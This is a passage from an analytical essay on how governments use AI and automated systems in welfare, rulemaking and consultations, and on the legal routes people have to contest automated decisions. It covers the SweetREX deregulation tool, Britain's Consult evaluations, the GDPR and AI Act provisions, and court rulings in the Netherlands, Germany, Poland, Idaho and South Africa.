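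Comparing turnout by county would not be enough. If 10% of a county's adults receive benefits and automation lowers their turnout by three percentage points, the county's turnout falls by only 0.3 points, which would disappear among the other differences between counties. Researchers would need records on individuals. To have a good chance of detecting a change of size *d* when a share *p* of people normally vote, a study needs roughly

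16 × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *d*²

people in each group. With *p* at 40% and *d* at three points, that is about 4,300. The real number would be several times larger, because whole counties switched at once and neighbours vote in the same local races. The 2008 election was also an awkward one to study. Barack Obama's campaign worked hard to win Indiana, and the counties that kept their caseworkers included Indianapolis, where it could find many new voters.

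A planned experiment would give better evidence. Agencies often introduce a new system a few offices at a time, and they could choose the order at random. Some offices would keep their caseworkers, some would get the software, and some would get the same software plus a named person whom claimants could reach. To separate the effect of how claimants are treated from the effect of changes in their payments, researchers would look closely at people whose payments stayed the same. They would follow everyone through at least two elections, because the effect faded in Oregon but lasted in Finland.

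Denmark would be a good place to study how administration by AI affects political participation, because the state keeps linked records on the whole population. The Max Planck Institute's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) announces a follow-up to the study of welfare claimants that will use Statistics Denmark's systems to reach vulnerable people there. The follow-up will ask for their views on administrative decisions rather than observe what they do, but the same records could in principle support both.

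Turnout alone would be too crude a measure, because a person can vote in every election and still have no way to object to a benefit rule. The researchers would also have to collect appeals, complaints and letters to legislators, sort them by whether the writer disputes a case, a rule or a goal, and ask people who submitted none whether they were satisfied. If complaints halved in the automated offices and satisfaction rose, the software would probably just be making fewer mistakes. But if satisfaction fell, people would have stopped objecting while they still had reason to.

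## Early reports on AI that replaces staff, drafts rules and reads public comments

HMRC's travel match and Australia's aged-care formula applied existing goals. Since 2025, governments have begun to use generative AI for work that helps set or change goals, such as choosing which rules to repeal, drafting new ones and summarising what the public thinks of them. Governments have mostly announced far more than they have put into use, and hardly anyone has measured the effects.

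| Programme | What officials announced | Known use | What anyone has measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| US tool for repealing rules | Half of about 200,000 federal rules gone by January 2026 | Tried at two agencies, with no known repeal | Nothing published |
| US transport rules | A draft in 20 minutes | One unpublished aviation rule, as of January 2026 | Nothing published |
| Albania's AI minister | An AI that awards all public contracts | An assistant on the government's website, as of late 2025 | Nothing known on contracts |
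| Emirates' lawmaking system | Drafting up to 70% faster | Unclear from outside | Nothing known |
| British consultation tools | Months of reading done in hours | Several live consultations | Agreement with human reviewers |

### An American tool for repealing rules

The Trump administration pressed agencies to adopt AI while it was cutting their staff. In April 2025 the White House budget office encouraged them to expand their use of it, according to the advocacy group Public Citizen. By January 2026 the Transportation Department had lost a net total of nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers, ProPublica reported. There is little evidence that software took over their work. The cuts were a separate policy, and also removed people who could have checked the software. A speaker at an event covered by Newhouse (2025) described an "exodus" from government just as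 it needed staff who understood AI.

The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team associated with Elon Musk, wanted to use AI to repeal federal regulations. It estimated in slides that about 100,000 of 200,000 were worth cutting, according to PYMNTS's *DOGE Develops Custom AI Model for Regulatory ‘Delete’ List*. Far fewer had been repealed by the plan's deadline, a year into Trump's term.

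Documents that the legal group Democracy Forward obtained show how DOGE meant its tool, SweetREX, to work at the housing department. A language model would compare each section of the department's regulations with nine criteria, following more than 8,000 words of instructions. Some criteria are legal, such as whether a statute clearly supports the rule. Others are political, such as whether a rule appears to cost private parties more than the public gains. Staff would then review the recommendations in a spreadsheet. *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026), the guide and slides for these reviewers, calls elimination "the default case". How much a reviewer had to write depended on the direction of the disagreement:

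| Tool's recommendation | Reviewer's view | Explanation required |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | Delete | None |
| Delete | Keep | Three or four sentences |
| Keep | Keep | None |
| Keep | Delete | About one sentence |

An office that wanted to save 200 sections marked for deletion would therefore have to write 600 to 800 sentences. This default may be fair, since a rule that nobody will write a paragraph to defend may deserve to go, and legislators sometimes pass laws that expire unless somebody renews them. Staff also kept the final say. But Livermore's friction works only if officials are willing to object, and here objecting took more effort than agreeing, when officials had reason to fear for their jobs.

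The guide would also have affected how the public could object. Staff would recommend a faster procedure for repeals they expected to be uncontroversial, so they would have to judge whether people would object before the public had seen the proposal. If the department did collect comments, software would group them into arguments, and staff would select the arguments they thought belonged in the final rule.

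It is unclear how much of this happened. FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* reports that a person familiar with the documents could not tell whether the department had repealed any rule based on the tool's recommendations, and that the department's AI inventory does not list the tool. *DOGE Builds AI Tool to Cut 50 Percent of Federal Regulations* reports that a housing employee said the tool had made several errors. According to the slides, the tool would cut the time that rulemaking takes by more than 90%, assuming people could get through 100,000 comments in under two days. But a former Labor Department employee told FedScoop that this work often took weeks, even for rules the department was trying to finish quickly.

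Goodwin and Salem (2026), in *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government 'for the People'?*, argue that AI moves policymaking into purchasing contracts. Much then depends on how an agency configures the system it buys, and the public can't comment on those choices as it could on a proposed rule. Their main example is the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic, which refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. That dispute became very public, which makes it an awkward example. SweetREX, which the Center for Progressive Reform discusses in similar terms, fits the argument better because its criteria could have affected every housing regulation, and the public saw the full guide only after a freedom of information request.

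### Transport rules in 20 minutes

In December 2025 the US Transportation Department showed more than 100 employees how Google's Gemini model could draft rules. ProPublica, citing internal records and interviews with six employees, reports that the presenter expected Gemini to do 80% to 90% of the work. The department's general counsel later said that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes and that he wanted "good enough" rules. He aimed to go from an idea to a complete draft ready for White House review in 30 days.

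In the demonstration, Gemini produced a document that looked like a notice of a proposed rule but apparently lacked the text of the rule. Employees worried about errors in rules that keep aircraft flying and stop gas pipelines from exploding. Current models would make fewer such mistakes, so this objection is now weaker.

Better models may not solve one problem with the preamble to a rule, where an agency explains its choice and answers objections. Anyone who wants to dispute a rule starts from the agency's reasons, although the presenter had a point in calling most of this text "word salad", given the 200-page preamble that Caputo describes. A model can write convincing reasons for a rule that officials chose on other grounds, and critics would then be arguing against a text that does not represent what anybody at the agency thought. Government lawyers could write such reasons long before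 AI, but it took them longer and more of their colleagues knew about it. Newhouse (2026), in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, reports growing concern that AI will make agencies' decisions harder to explain and defend.

Dispute could also weaken if AI helps departments propose rules faster. Suppose a passengers' group can study 20 proposed rules a year. If the department goes from proposing 40 a year to 200, the share the group can study falls from half to a tenth. The group could use AI to keep up, and the department could use AI to read what the group sends. An official at the Federal Transit Administration has predicted that people will eventually just monitor "AI-to-AI interactions". Many objections could then pass between the two sides without an official having to think about any of them.

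As of January 2026, ProPublica knew of only one rule that the department had drafted with AI, and the department had not published it. Two senior technology officials doubted the department's claim to be leading the government, and one called it marketing. The Treasury also reported a tool that finds rules to rescind and drafts documents, according to *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026). The Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* reports that by August 2026 several agencies were using or testing AI in rulemaking, mainly to manage public comments.

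### Albania and the United Arab Emirates

Diella, the Albanian avatar that Livermore discusses, began in January 2025 as an assistant on the government's website. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as a minister who would take charge of public procurement. The decree on the new cabinet made Rama responsible for setting up and running Diella, so a human politician still answers for it. By the end of 2025 there was no public record of Diella awarding a contract.

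That December, anti-corruption prosecutors accused the head of the state agency that built Diella of rigging tenders. The accusation may not be true, and it concerned officials rather than the software. But the plan still depends on people to write the criteria for awarding contracts and enter the bids, and a corrupt official could tamper with either.

The United Arab Emirates announced in April 2025 that a new office would use AI to help draft and revise laws. The system would link laws to court rulings and public services, track the laws' effects and suggest amendments. In June the government said an AI system would join the cabinet as an advisory member from January 2026. Outsiders can check little of what either system has done.

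The Emirates have no political parties, and their Federal National Council can only advise on laws, so there was little open political dispute for AI to weaken. The plan shows that a government can revise its rules without any such dispute. Software could spot a licensing law that slows down new businesses and propose a better one every month, while the rulers alone decided to make new businesses the priority.

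### How a language model sorts consultation responses

Britain has published much better evidence. Its government runs about 600 public consultations a year, and some attract more than 100,000 responses. The Incubator for AI, a team inside the government, built a tool called Consult to sort them. Suppose a department proposes to move applications for a disability benefit online. It receives 10,000 responses, and 30 of them point out that the website logs out people who need long rests. (This example is invented.) The process, which DSIT's *Consult* describes in part, goes roughly as follows:

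1. A language model labels each response as agreeing or disagreeing with the proposal.
2. It proposes topics that appear in the responses, such as "the form times out during rests".
3. It merges topics with similar meanings, so this one may become part of "the website is hard to use".
4. It rewrites the topics in neutral words, such as "usability of the website".
5. Officials edit and approve the list of themes.
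6. The model assigns one or more themes from the list to each response.
7. A dashboard shows how often each theme appears and lets officials read the original responses.

By the last step, a fault that logs users out, and that a programmer could fix in an afternoon, may appear only as 30 mentions of usability. Those labels are all correct, but an official would have to open the responses that describe the fault to learn about it.

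### Agreement with human reviewers

Consult's evaluators measure agreement with a number called an F1 score. If the tool assigns *t* themes to a response, a reviewer assigns *r*, and *s* of these are the same, the score for that response is

2 × *s* / (*t* + *r*).

The score runs from 0 to 1, and the evaluators average it over all the responses. If the tool finds two themes in a response and the reviewer finds the same two plus a third, the score is 0.8. So a tool could miss one theme in every such response and still get a score many people would call good.

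The tool's first live test was on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures such as injections. Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025), in *Consult Evaluation*, report that reviewers left the tool's themes unchanged for 60% of responses. The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) reports that 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses to a much larger British consultation on disability benefits, and that a single reviewer changed nothing in 73% of cases. *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025), from Britain's Department for Transport, reports tests of the department's separate tool, some with reviewers correcting its answers and others with people working without seeing them.

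| Comparison | Did people see the tool's answer first? | Average F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Consult and a reviewer, cosmetic procedures | Yes | 0.76 |
| Consult and a reviewer, disability benefits | Yes | 0.82 |
| Two reviewers, disability benefits | Yes | 0.71 |
| Transport tool and a reviewer | Yes | 0.93 |
| Transport tool and human analysts | No | 0.75 |

The Incubator for AI concludes from the disability consultation that Consult's answers matched the reviewers' answers more closely than the reviewers' answers matched each other. The design of the test made this result likely, so it doesn't prove that the tool is as good as a person. Both reviewers started from Consult's answer and changed what they disagreed with. If each leaves the answer alone 73% of the time, independently of the other, both leave it alone in only 53% of cases (0.73 × 0.73). In the rest, they match only if they make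 the same change. Two people who edit the same draft will often differ more from each other than from the draft, even if the draft is poor.

The transport results also suggest that seeing the tool's answer increases agreement, although the two tests used different questions. News coverage has tended to repeat the more flattering figures. Think Digital Partners' *DfT turns to AI to tackle consultation data overload* (2026) gives the transport tool's accuracy as up to 90%, but in the blind test the tool found 75% of the human analysts' themes.

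### How a rare objection gets lost

In the invented consultation, suppose the tool scores 0.82 on the other 9,970 responses and zero on the 30 about being logged out. The average is then

0.997 × 0.82 + 0.003 × 0 = 0.8175,

which still rounds to 0.82. No evaluator would notice the difference, and the most common themes would keep their places in the ranking.

The published tests mostly look for common themes. The disability evaluation compared rankings only for themes that appeared in at least 5% of the responses to a question. If a question had 5,000 responses, a point made by 249 people would be left out. Reviewers chose "none of the above" for 4.5% of responses, or about 3,200, because these made a substantive point that was missing from the list. The evaluators reasonably took this low share as reassurance that they had not overlooked any common theme, but a rare objection would be among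 these responses.

In the Scottish test, reviewers labelled responses as raising an "other" theme 793 times, while Consult did so 47 times. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added this label, they also removed one saying that the person had given no reason, so Consult had recorded some people with unusual reasons as giving none. Reviewers also used "other" by mistake or for general negativity, so not all 793 were real omissions. They later decided that most of the missing themes had been on Consult's first, longer list, before the model and the officials shortened it.

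Officials who use the transport tool check its themes by reading a random sample of responses. In the department's example, reading 120 out of 5,000 gives 95% confidence of seeing every theme if there are 15 themes and each appears in at least 5% of responses. An objection that appears in one response in 1,000 has only about an 11% chance (1 − 0.999¹²⁰) of being in that sample.

Errors in choosing themes also distort the counts. The Department for Transport cites a 2024 study by Francis and colleagues in which language models both chose the themes and assigned them to responses. Their best score against an entirely human analysis was 0.45, because the models couldn't assign a theme that was missing from their list. Newer models would probably score higher but would still have this problem.

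Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) acknowledge in *Position* that summaries by language models often under-represent minority views, citing several earlier studies. The admission carries some weight because they argue for using AI in public deliberation. The disability evaluation found that Consult did equally well on responses from disabled and non-disabled people, but this doesn't show how well it handles an objection that only a few people in either group raised.

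Rare objections matter because a consultation is not a vote. Respondents choose to take part, and the Department for Transport warns that a common theme need not carry more weight than a rare one. If HMRC had consulted on its Child Benefit checks, one letter from somebody who flies out of Belfast and comes home through Dublin would have been more useful than a thousand letters supporting action against fraud.

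### Whether more people would be heard

Human analysts lose rare objections too. They usually draw up their list of themes from a sample, and the Department for Transport recommends reading 100 to 200 responses. A sample of 200 has an 18% chance of including an objection that one person in 1,000 makes. Analysts can add themes later, but for very large consultations they sometimes don't read the rest of the responses. The transport tool processes every response. About half of the themes it produced in the blind test had no match on the human list. Some may have been inventions, but others were probably real views that the analysts had missed or thought unimportant.

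Designers can also tell a model to look for rare points. The transport tool separately lists points that only a few people raise but that could matter for policy, which the department calls "golden insights". When the tool was in live use, reviewers kept most of them. This is the best solution so far to the problem of objections getting lost, although the department tested it only with reviewers who had already seen the tool's list.

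The department estimates that its tool has saved 15,000 hours on 200,000 responses. Officials could use that time to hold more consultations, or to ask open questions where they now ask people to tick boxes. Enríquez and colleagues point out that people who comment on a proposed rule rarely engage with one another. They want AI to help thousands of citizens do so, but to have no role in the decision itself. A tool that only sorts responses faster does not help citizens engage with one another.

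Reading a response also doesn't oblige anybody to act on it. The disability consultation closed on 30 June 2025. The next day, facing a revolt by its own MPs, the government dropped a plan to restrict a disability benefit called the Personal Independence Payment. The government had not asked about that plan in the consultation, but a campaign website had collected responses about losing the payment, and Consult sorted those as well. In the first round of checks, which came after the MPs had forced the change, Consult agreed with reviewers slightly less than they agreed with each other, and all the agreement scores were below 0.5.

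The teams that built the British tools also ran these evaluations. They described their methods in unusual detail and published unfavourable results, but they chose what to measure. An outsider could run a more direct test by adding ten rare, serious objections to the responses from an old consultation. The tool would analyse one copy and a human team another. Officials who had read only the summaries would then list the objections they knew about. For the American and Albanian programmes, even a public list of the rules and contracts in which AI played a part would be an improvement.

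## Court rulings and individual rights to challenge automated decisions

If officials miss an objection in a consultation, someone hurt by the rule may be able to raise it later in a lawsuit. Judges have to respond to the person who sues, while officials reading a summary of 10,000 comments don't have to respond to each commenter. But judges can consider only the questions the law allows that person to raise, and most rights to challenge automated decisions concern one decision at a time.

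South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month (about $23) to adults with almost no money. Software checks applicants' bank accounts every month, and the income limit is R624. Suppose a neighbour sends a woman R700 to buy paint for him, and the software counts it as her income. (She is invented, but applicants complained of mistakes like this.) To get her grant, she needs:

- notice that the agency has refused her;
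- an explanation that mentions the R700;
- a chance to respond that the money was for the neighbour's paint;
- a review by a person with the authority to believe her;
- a changed result, meaning that the agency pays her.

Each of these rights is of little use without the others. In *Institute for Economic Justice v Minister of Social Development* (Twala, 2025), the High Court judgment on the grant, the judge noted that the government had conceded its appeal process did not allow new evidence. So even an applicant who knew which deposit had disqualified her could not have submitted a letter from the neighbour.

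Even if the woman's challenge succeeds, she gets R370 and the rule stays the same. The software will still count the next applicant's errand money as income, and nobody will have had to defend the R624 limit.

### Article 22 in European courts

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has been the EU's main data protection law since 2018. According to *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026), its Article 22 applies to decisions about a person that rest solely on automated processing and have a legal or similarly significant effect. The article covers fixed formulas as well as AI. European regulators wrote in 2017 that human involvement must be more than "a token review" to take a decision outside the article. They also read Article 22 as a prohibition, which protects people even if they never complain.

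An organisation may still automate such decisions if a contract makes it necessary, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises it. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can always demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Governments mostly rely on an authorising law. That law must contain suitable safeguards, but legislators choose them. A welfare claimant may therefore have fewer guaranteed rights than a bank customer.

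A lender refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave them a poor score. SCHUFA would explain its scoring only in general terms and argued that the lender had made the decision. But the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated. In December 2023 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

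This reasoning could matter a great deal in government, where one agency often flags a case and another acts on it, as the Home Office and HMRC did with travel records. The ruling does not bind British courts, because it came after Brexit. The reasoning still leaves out many decisions. AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024) gives the example of an algorithm that only selects people for officials to investigate for fraud.

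In the Dun & Bradstreet Austria case, a phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment had rated her a credit risk. The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that she was entitled to know the procedure and principles that the credit agency had actually applied to her data. Telling her how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but just giving her a complex formula would not, because she probably couldn't understand it. If an agency claims that the information is a trade secret, it has to give the disputed information to a regulator or a court, which decides how much she can see. The ruling partly answers Danaher's complaint that trade secrets prevent people from examining how software selected them.

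An explanation of one decision can also reveal a rule that affects other people. If the customer learns that she would have got the contract with an address two streets away, other people may want to dispute the use of addresses. The SCHUFA ruling began with one person's complaint and led the German government to put a bill before parliament that would have banned the use of names and home addresses in credit scores. The bill lapsed when the governing coalition collapsed.

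### The gap in Britain's Article 22C

Britain replaced its version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026. Organisations that follow the safeguards in Article 22C may now automate most significant decisions, with tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, explains that the safeguards include rights to receive information about the decision, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

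The rights in Article 22C don't apply if a human was meaningfully involved in the decision, even if AI materially influenced the outcome. Suppose software alone stops the Khan family's benefit, while an official stops the Reed family's after spending ten minutes on an AI recommendation. The Khans have all the Article 22C rights, but the Reeds have none if those ten minutes count as meaningful involvement. The Reeds may still find it just as hard to learn why they lost their money. Both families keep the ordinary right to appeal the decision.

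The gap gives an agency a reason to involve an official. Doing so may prevent some mistakes, but it also relieves the agency of its duty under this article to explain its software. The gap will probably matter more as AI improves, because an official who receives good recommendations will nearly always agree with them, and a court may find it hard to distinguish careful agreement from habit.

Huq argues that officials' older duty to find out the relevant facts before deciding could fill part of the gap. In 1976 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled against an education secretary who had ordered the council in Tameside to go ahead with a plan to abolish its grammar schools. He thought there was too little time to select grammar-school pupils, and teachers had threatened not to help, but he had not found out whether the council could manage a reasonable selection without them.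 In Huq's view, an official who relies heavily on an AI recommendation must similarly find out whether the system is suitable and reliable.

That would help to bring the whole system into dispute, since evidence that a tool is unreliable for one claimant will usually be relevant to many others. But the duty to make adequate inquiries is weak. Courts intervene only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the inquiries it made, a test that judges explained in a 2014 case about the reburial of Richard III. Paul Craig, a scholar of administrative law, questions whether this test is strict enough for AI. HMRC might have failed even this test, because the Home Office had warned it that travel data alone could not establish residence.

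### Articles 27 and 86 of the AI Act

*Article 86* of the EU's AI Act gives people in the Reeds' position the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The system must also be "high-risk", a category that includes many uses in welfare, policing and migration. The right applies even if an official made the final decision.

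The article gives people a right to an explanation, but not to a reply, a review or a new result. It also excludes simple fixed formulas, because the AI Act does not cover software that only applies rules written by people. It would not have covered Robodebt's averaging. AlgoSoc warns that organisations can also avoid the article by arguing that a tool performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and so is not high-risk.

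Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires public bodies to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they use it. They must describe who could suffer harm, how humans will oversee the system, and what they will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain. This might allow a dispute to happen earlier, while the agency can still change its plans, but it gives no individual a right to take part. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU’s AI Act* argues that Article 27 sets a minimum and that national authorities can demand more rigorous scrutiny.

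Both articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026. A month earlier, the EU adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed Article 27 to 2 December 2027 for systems in areas such as welfare and policing. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* attributes the delay to late technical standards and guidance.

Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026 because legislators did not postpone its chapter. It is unclear how much people can use it yet, since the rules on which systems count as high-risk start only in December 2027. The Act will cover systems already in use by then only if their design changes significantly, although public authorities must make theirs comply by 2 August 2030. A claimant subject to an older benefits system could therefore wait more than three and a half years for a clear right to an explanation.

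### Home-care budgets in Idaho

American claimants rely on the Constitution, which forbids the government to take a person's property without due process of law. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court applied this rule to welfare and required the government to give notice, reasons and a hearing before stopping payments. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it told judges to weigh the person's interest, the risk of error, the value of further safeguards, and the burden those safeguards would place on the government.

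In simplified form, a hearing is worth holding if

*e* × *k* × *h* > *c*,

where *e* is the share of decisions that are wrong, *k* is the share of those errors that a hearing would catch, *h* is the harm of a wrong decision and *c* is the cost of a hearing. Judges don't calculate this, but the formula shows where their reasoning leads. If 10% of decisions are wrong and hearings catch half of the errors, a hearing is worthwhile if a wrong decision does more than 20 times as much harm as the hearing costs. If software cuts the error rate to 2%, the harm has to be 100 times the cost.

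More accurate software therefore weakens the case for a hearing. In *Mathews*, the Court let the government stop disability payments before holding a hearing, partly because it considered medical reports reliable. The test also does not account for people who think the agency correctly applied a bad rule. The Court had held in 1915 that people affected by a general rule must take their objections to politicians.

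A due-process case in Idaho overturned a formula that the state's health department had used to cut the care budgets of adults with developmental disabilities. The formula was based on past spending, and officials at first refused to reveal it, calling it a trade secret. The American Civil Liberties Union sued on behalf of about 4,000 people, and its experts eventually examined how the department had built the formula. They found that the department had discarded most of the records it started with because of errors and gaps.

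In 2016 a federal judge held that the formula was so unreliable that using it to set budgets was arbitrary and therefore violated due process. He also faulted the appeals process, because many participants could not argue against the formula without help. In a settlement, the department agreed to develop a new method with the participants' involvement, which took years.

In 2018, an Arkansas state judge ruled that the department had not given the public proper notice of the change to its home-care algorithm. Such a ruling can send the whole rule back for public comment, whereas a due-process claim about one person's hours can end with an adjustment to those hours alone.

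| | GDPR Article 22 | UK Article 22C | AI Act Article 86 | US due process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it apply if an official decides? | Only if the official's part is a formality, or a score largely settles the matter | Only if the official's part is not meaningful | Yes | Yes |
| Notice | Yes | Yes | Not in this article | Yes |
| Explanation | Yes | Information about the decision | Yes | Yes |
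| Chance to respond | Yes, or as the authorising law provides | Yes | No | Yes |
| Human review | Yes, or as the authorising law provides | Yes | No | Yes |
| Changed result | If the challenge succeeds | If the challenge succeeds | No | If the challenge succeeds |

### Judgments that sent a rule back to politicians

SyRI was a Dutch system that combined records from tax, benefits and other agencies and used a risk model to flag people who might be committing fraud. The authorities aimed it at poorer neighbourhoods. They did not have to tell people that the model had flagged them, and they kept the model secret. People could therefore make little use of their individual rights to contest a decision. Civil rights groups, a trade union and two writers challenged the legislation itself.

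The district court in The Hague struck down that legislation on 5 February 2020. It accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate goal, but the European Convention on Human Rights requires a fair balance between such a goal and the intrusion on private life. The court could not check that balance because the state would not show how the model worked. The court also saw a risk of bias against poor people and migrants.

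The government did not appeal. In December 2020, the same month as the report on the childcare benefits affair, the lower house passed a bill that let named partnerships of public and private bodies pool and analyse data, mainly on serious crime. Critics called it "Super SyRI". The senate approved it only in 2024. The legislature kept much of the power to analyse people's data, but only after years of argument, whereas it had approved SyRI with very little debate.

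Germany's Federal Constitutional Court gave German legislatures more specific instructions on 16 February 2023. Police in Hesse were using Palantir software to search for links across their databases, and Hamburg had passed a similar law. The court held that such analysis could be lawful but that both states had set too few limits. It reasoned that analysis intrudes more on people if police combine more kinds of data, include more people who have given no cause for suspicion, or use software that draws its own conclusions. The greater the intrusion, the more serious and specific the danger must be to justify it.

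A legislature can therefore allow broad analysis for a few grave dangers, or limited analysis for more ordinary ones. The court required the legislature to make this basic choice itself, in public law, rather than leave it to the police. This is close to what critics of administration by software want, because elected politicians must vote on the threshold.

Hamburg's provision became void immediately. Hesse amended its law before the deadline at the end of September 2023 and kept the software. Bavaria and Baden-Württemberg later passed their own laws, in Baden-Württemberg's case after a long public argument about Palantir. The ruling made police data analysis harder to introduce quietly, but reduced its use little, if at all.

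In June 2018, Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled on narrow grounds in a case about the formula that job centres used to sort unemployed people into groups. The country's human rights commissioner had asked it to review the law behind the formula. The tribunal held that the constitution requires a statute to specify which personal data job centres use for profiling, so parliament could not leave that decision to a minister. It did not rule that the groups were unfair.

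Poland abolished the profiling in 2019, although parliament could have kept it by copying the minister's list into a statute. Auditors had criticised it and many job centres thought it was useless, so hardly anyone was left to defend it and a minor legal defect was enough to end it. The ruling in Hesse was much more fundamental, but the police there kept nearly the same system.

All three courts accepted that the government's goal was lawful, whether it was fighting fraud, preventing crime or directing help to unemployed people. The disputes were about what the state could do to pursue these goals.

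### The South African grant

The South African case also concerns how much the state owes people with no income. When the government rewrote the grant's rules in April 2022, it required people to apply online, gave the bank check priority over conflicting database records, and lowered the income limit to R350. Approvals fell from 10.9 million in March to 5.6 million in April. The Black Sash, a civil society organisation, sued over the limit, and the government settled by raising it to R624.

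The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign #PayTheGrants then challenged most of what remained. In January 2025 Judge Leonard Twala ruled in their favour. He found no reasonable justification for making vulnerable people apply only online, and held that gifts and one-off payments are not income. Fasken's *Breaking barriers high court declares SRD grant rules unconstitutional* (2025) reports that he also required appeals to allow new evidence.

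These parts of the ruling would help the woman with the paint money and everybody like her by changing the rules. Twala also ordered the government to plan for progressive increases in the grant and the income limit. The constitution gives people who cannot support themselves a right to social assistance, which the state must realise progressively within its available resources. According to IEJ's *SRD appeal hearing set for 25 August* (2026), he rejected the government's view that the grant was temporary and found that the flawed checks were designed to exclude eligible people. If he was right about the design of the checks, the software was serving an unstated goal of limiting spending, and its mistakes helped achieve it.

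The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. Damons (2026), in *South Africa*, reports that the Treasury estimated the changes would cost between R93 billion and R139 billion a year. Its lawyer argued that Twala had given too little attention to the separation of powers when he directed how the government should spend its money. A lawyer for the agency that runs the grant said that replacing automation with human intervention would cause "administrative paralysis", because about 15 million people were on the system.

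The applicants' lawyer replied that they wanted gradual increases. An extra R20 a month for 8.5 million people would cost about R2 billion a year, less than 1% of the social assistance budget at the time, whereas the Treasury's highest figure was more than half of that budget. The two sides were calculating the cost of different policies, roughly as one would expect in an argument over a goal.

Roberts (2026), in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*, reports that the applicants put the error rate of the databases at 33% and said that the agency rejected 99% of appeals. Both figures come from the applicants, but the second is less surprising if an appeal cannot consider new evidence, because checking the same records again will usually produce the same answer. The high rejection rate therefore does not prove that the first decisions were correct.

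As of 25 November 2026, the court had not ruled. The government had by then finished a permanent income support policy, which Cabinet had first seen in draft in November 2024. *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026) reports that the Treasury insisted on waiting for the ruling before the policy went any further, including to public consultation. So a case meant to enlarge the state's duty to poor people has delayed political debate about that duty. The Treasury also doubts that the policy is affordable, so it might have delayed it anyway.

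The Treasury's constitutional objection is serious, because voters can remove a finance minister but not a judge. It is weaker, though, because Judge Twala asked for a plan instead of fixing an amount himself, and because the rules he struck down were regulations made by ministers, not laws passed by parliament.

### Whether individual rights shrink a dispute

Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale, in *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), doubted that a right to an explanation would do much for people who lack the time and expertise to use it. A more political version of the criticism goes as follows:

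1. A right to challenge a decision belongs to the person whom the decision affects.
2. To win, that person usually has to show that the decision was wrong under the existing rule.
3. The agency then corrects the decision, and the person has no further reason to complain.
4. Stronger rights therefore produce more corrections, while the rule survives and looks fairer than before.

Robodebt fits this pattern almost perfectly, since the tribunal's rulings stayed unpublished and the department reduced debts when people went to court. An agency could handle challenges under Articles 22 and 22C the same way, because it can satisfy every safeguard in them by giving a persistent claimant her money.

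The reply is that test cases have forced governments to reconsider rules, and the judgments above support it. But it matters who brought them:

| Case | Who brought it | What it put back in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| SCHUFA | One loan applicant | Her score, and indirectly the rules for credit scoring |
| Dun & Bradstreet Austria | One phone customer | The explanation owed to her |
| Idaho | A class of about 4,000 people | The formula |
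| SyRI | Campaign groups, a union and two writers | The legislation |
| Hesse and Hamburg | People whose data police might analyse | The legislation |
| Poland | The human rights commissioner | Who may set the rules |
| South Africa | A think tank and a campaign group | The rules and the size of the grant |

Those who brought the Dutch, German, Polish and South African cases did not have to show that software had wronged them personally, so the government could not end a case by fixing one person's file. The criticism is largely right about individual rights to contest a decision, but the reply is right about lawsuits that attack a rule directly. A country could provide generously for one kind of challenge and hardly at all for the other. Article 86, for example, gives a person a right to an explanation, but her country's procedural law determines whether she can use that explanation to attack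 a rule.

Individual rights can still support a larger case. Lawyers need examples, and a claimant who receives a proper explanation can provide one. In 2018, German campaigners asked people to obtain their own SCHUFA records and donate them, because researchers needed many records to work out how the scoring treated different groups.

This selection of rulings makes courts look more useful than they are. Lawyers write far more about judgments that bring down a system than about claims that fail or that people cannot afford to bring. In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, parents' lawsuits at first only strengthened the rule. The political scientist Gerald Rosenberg argued in *The Hollow Hope* (1991) that American courts rarely produce major social change without support from other branches of government. The Polish and Hessian cases broadly fit his argument, because politicians' wishes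 determined whether the system survived.

Generative AI may greatly increase the number of individual challenges. In *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Boughey (2026) notes that language models have drastically increased the workload of many courts, tribunals and complaints bodies. If claimants can write a decent appeal in five minutes, a far larger share will appeal than the tiny share who reached a tribunal over Robodebt. An agency could use software to answer each appeal, and the rule behind the decisions might get no more attention than before. But a tribunal that received 5,000 appeals about the same kind of bank deposit could pick one as a lead case, hear it in public and apply the result to the rest. British tribunals already have the power to do this.

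## The record of registers, impact assessments, public participation and cancellations

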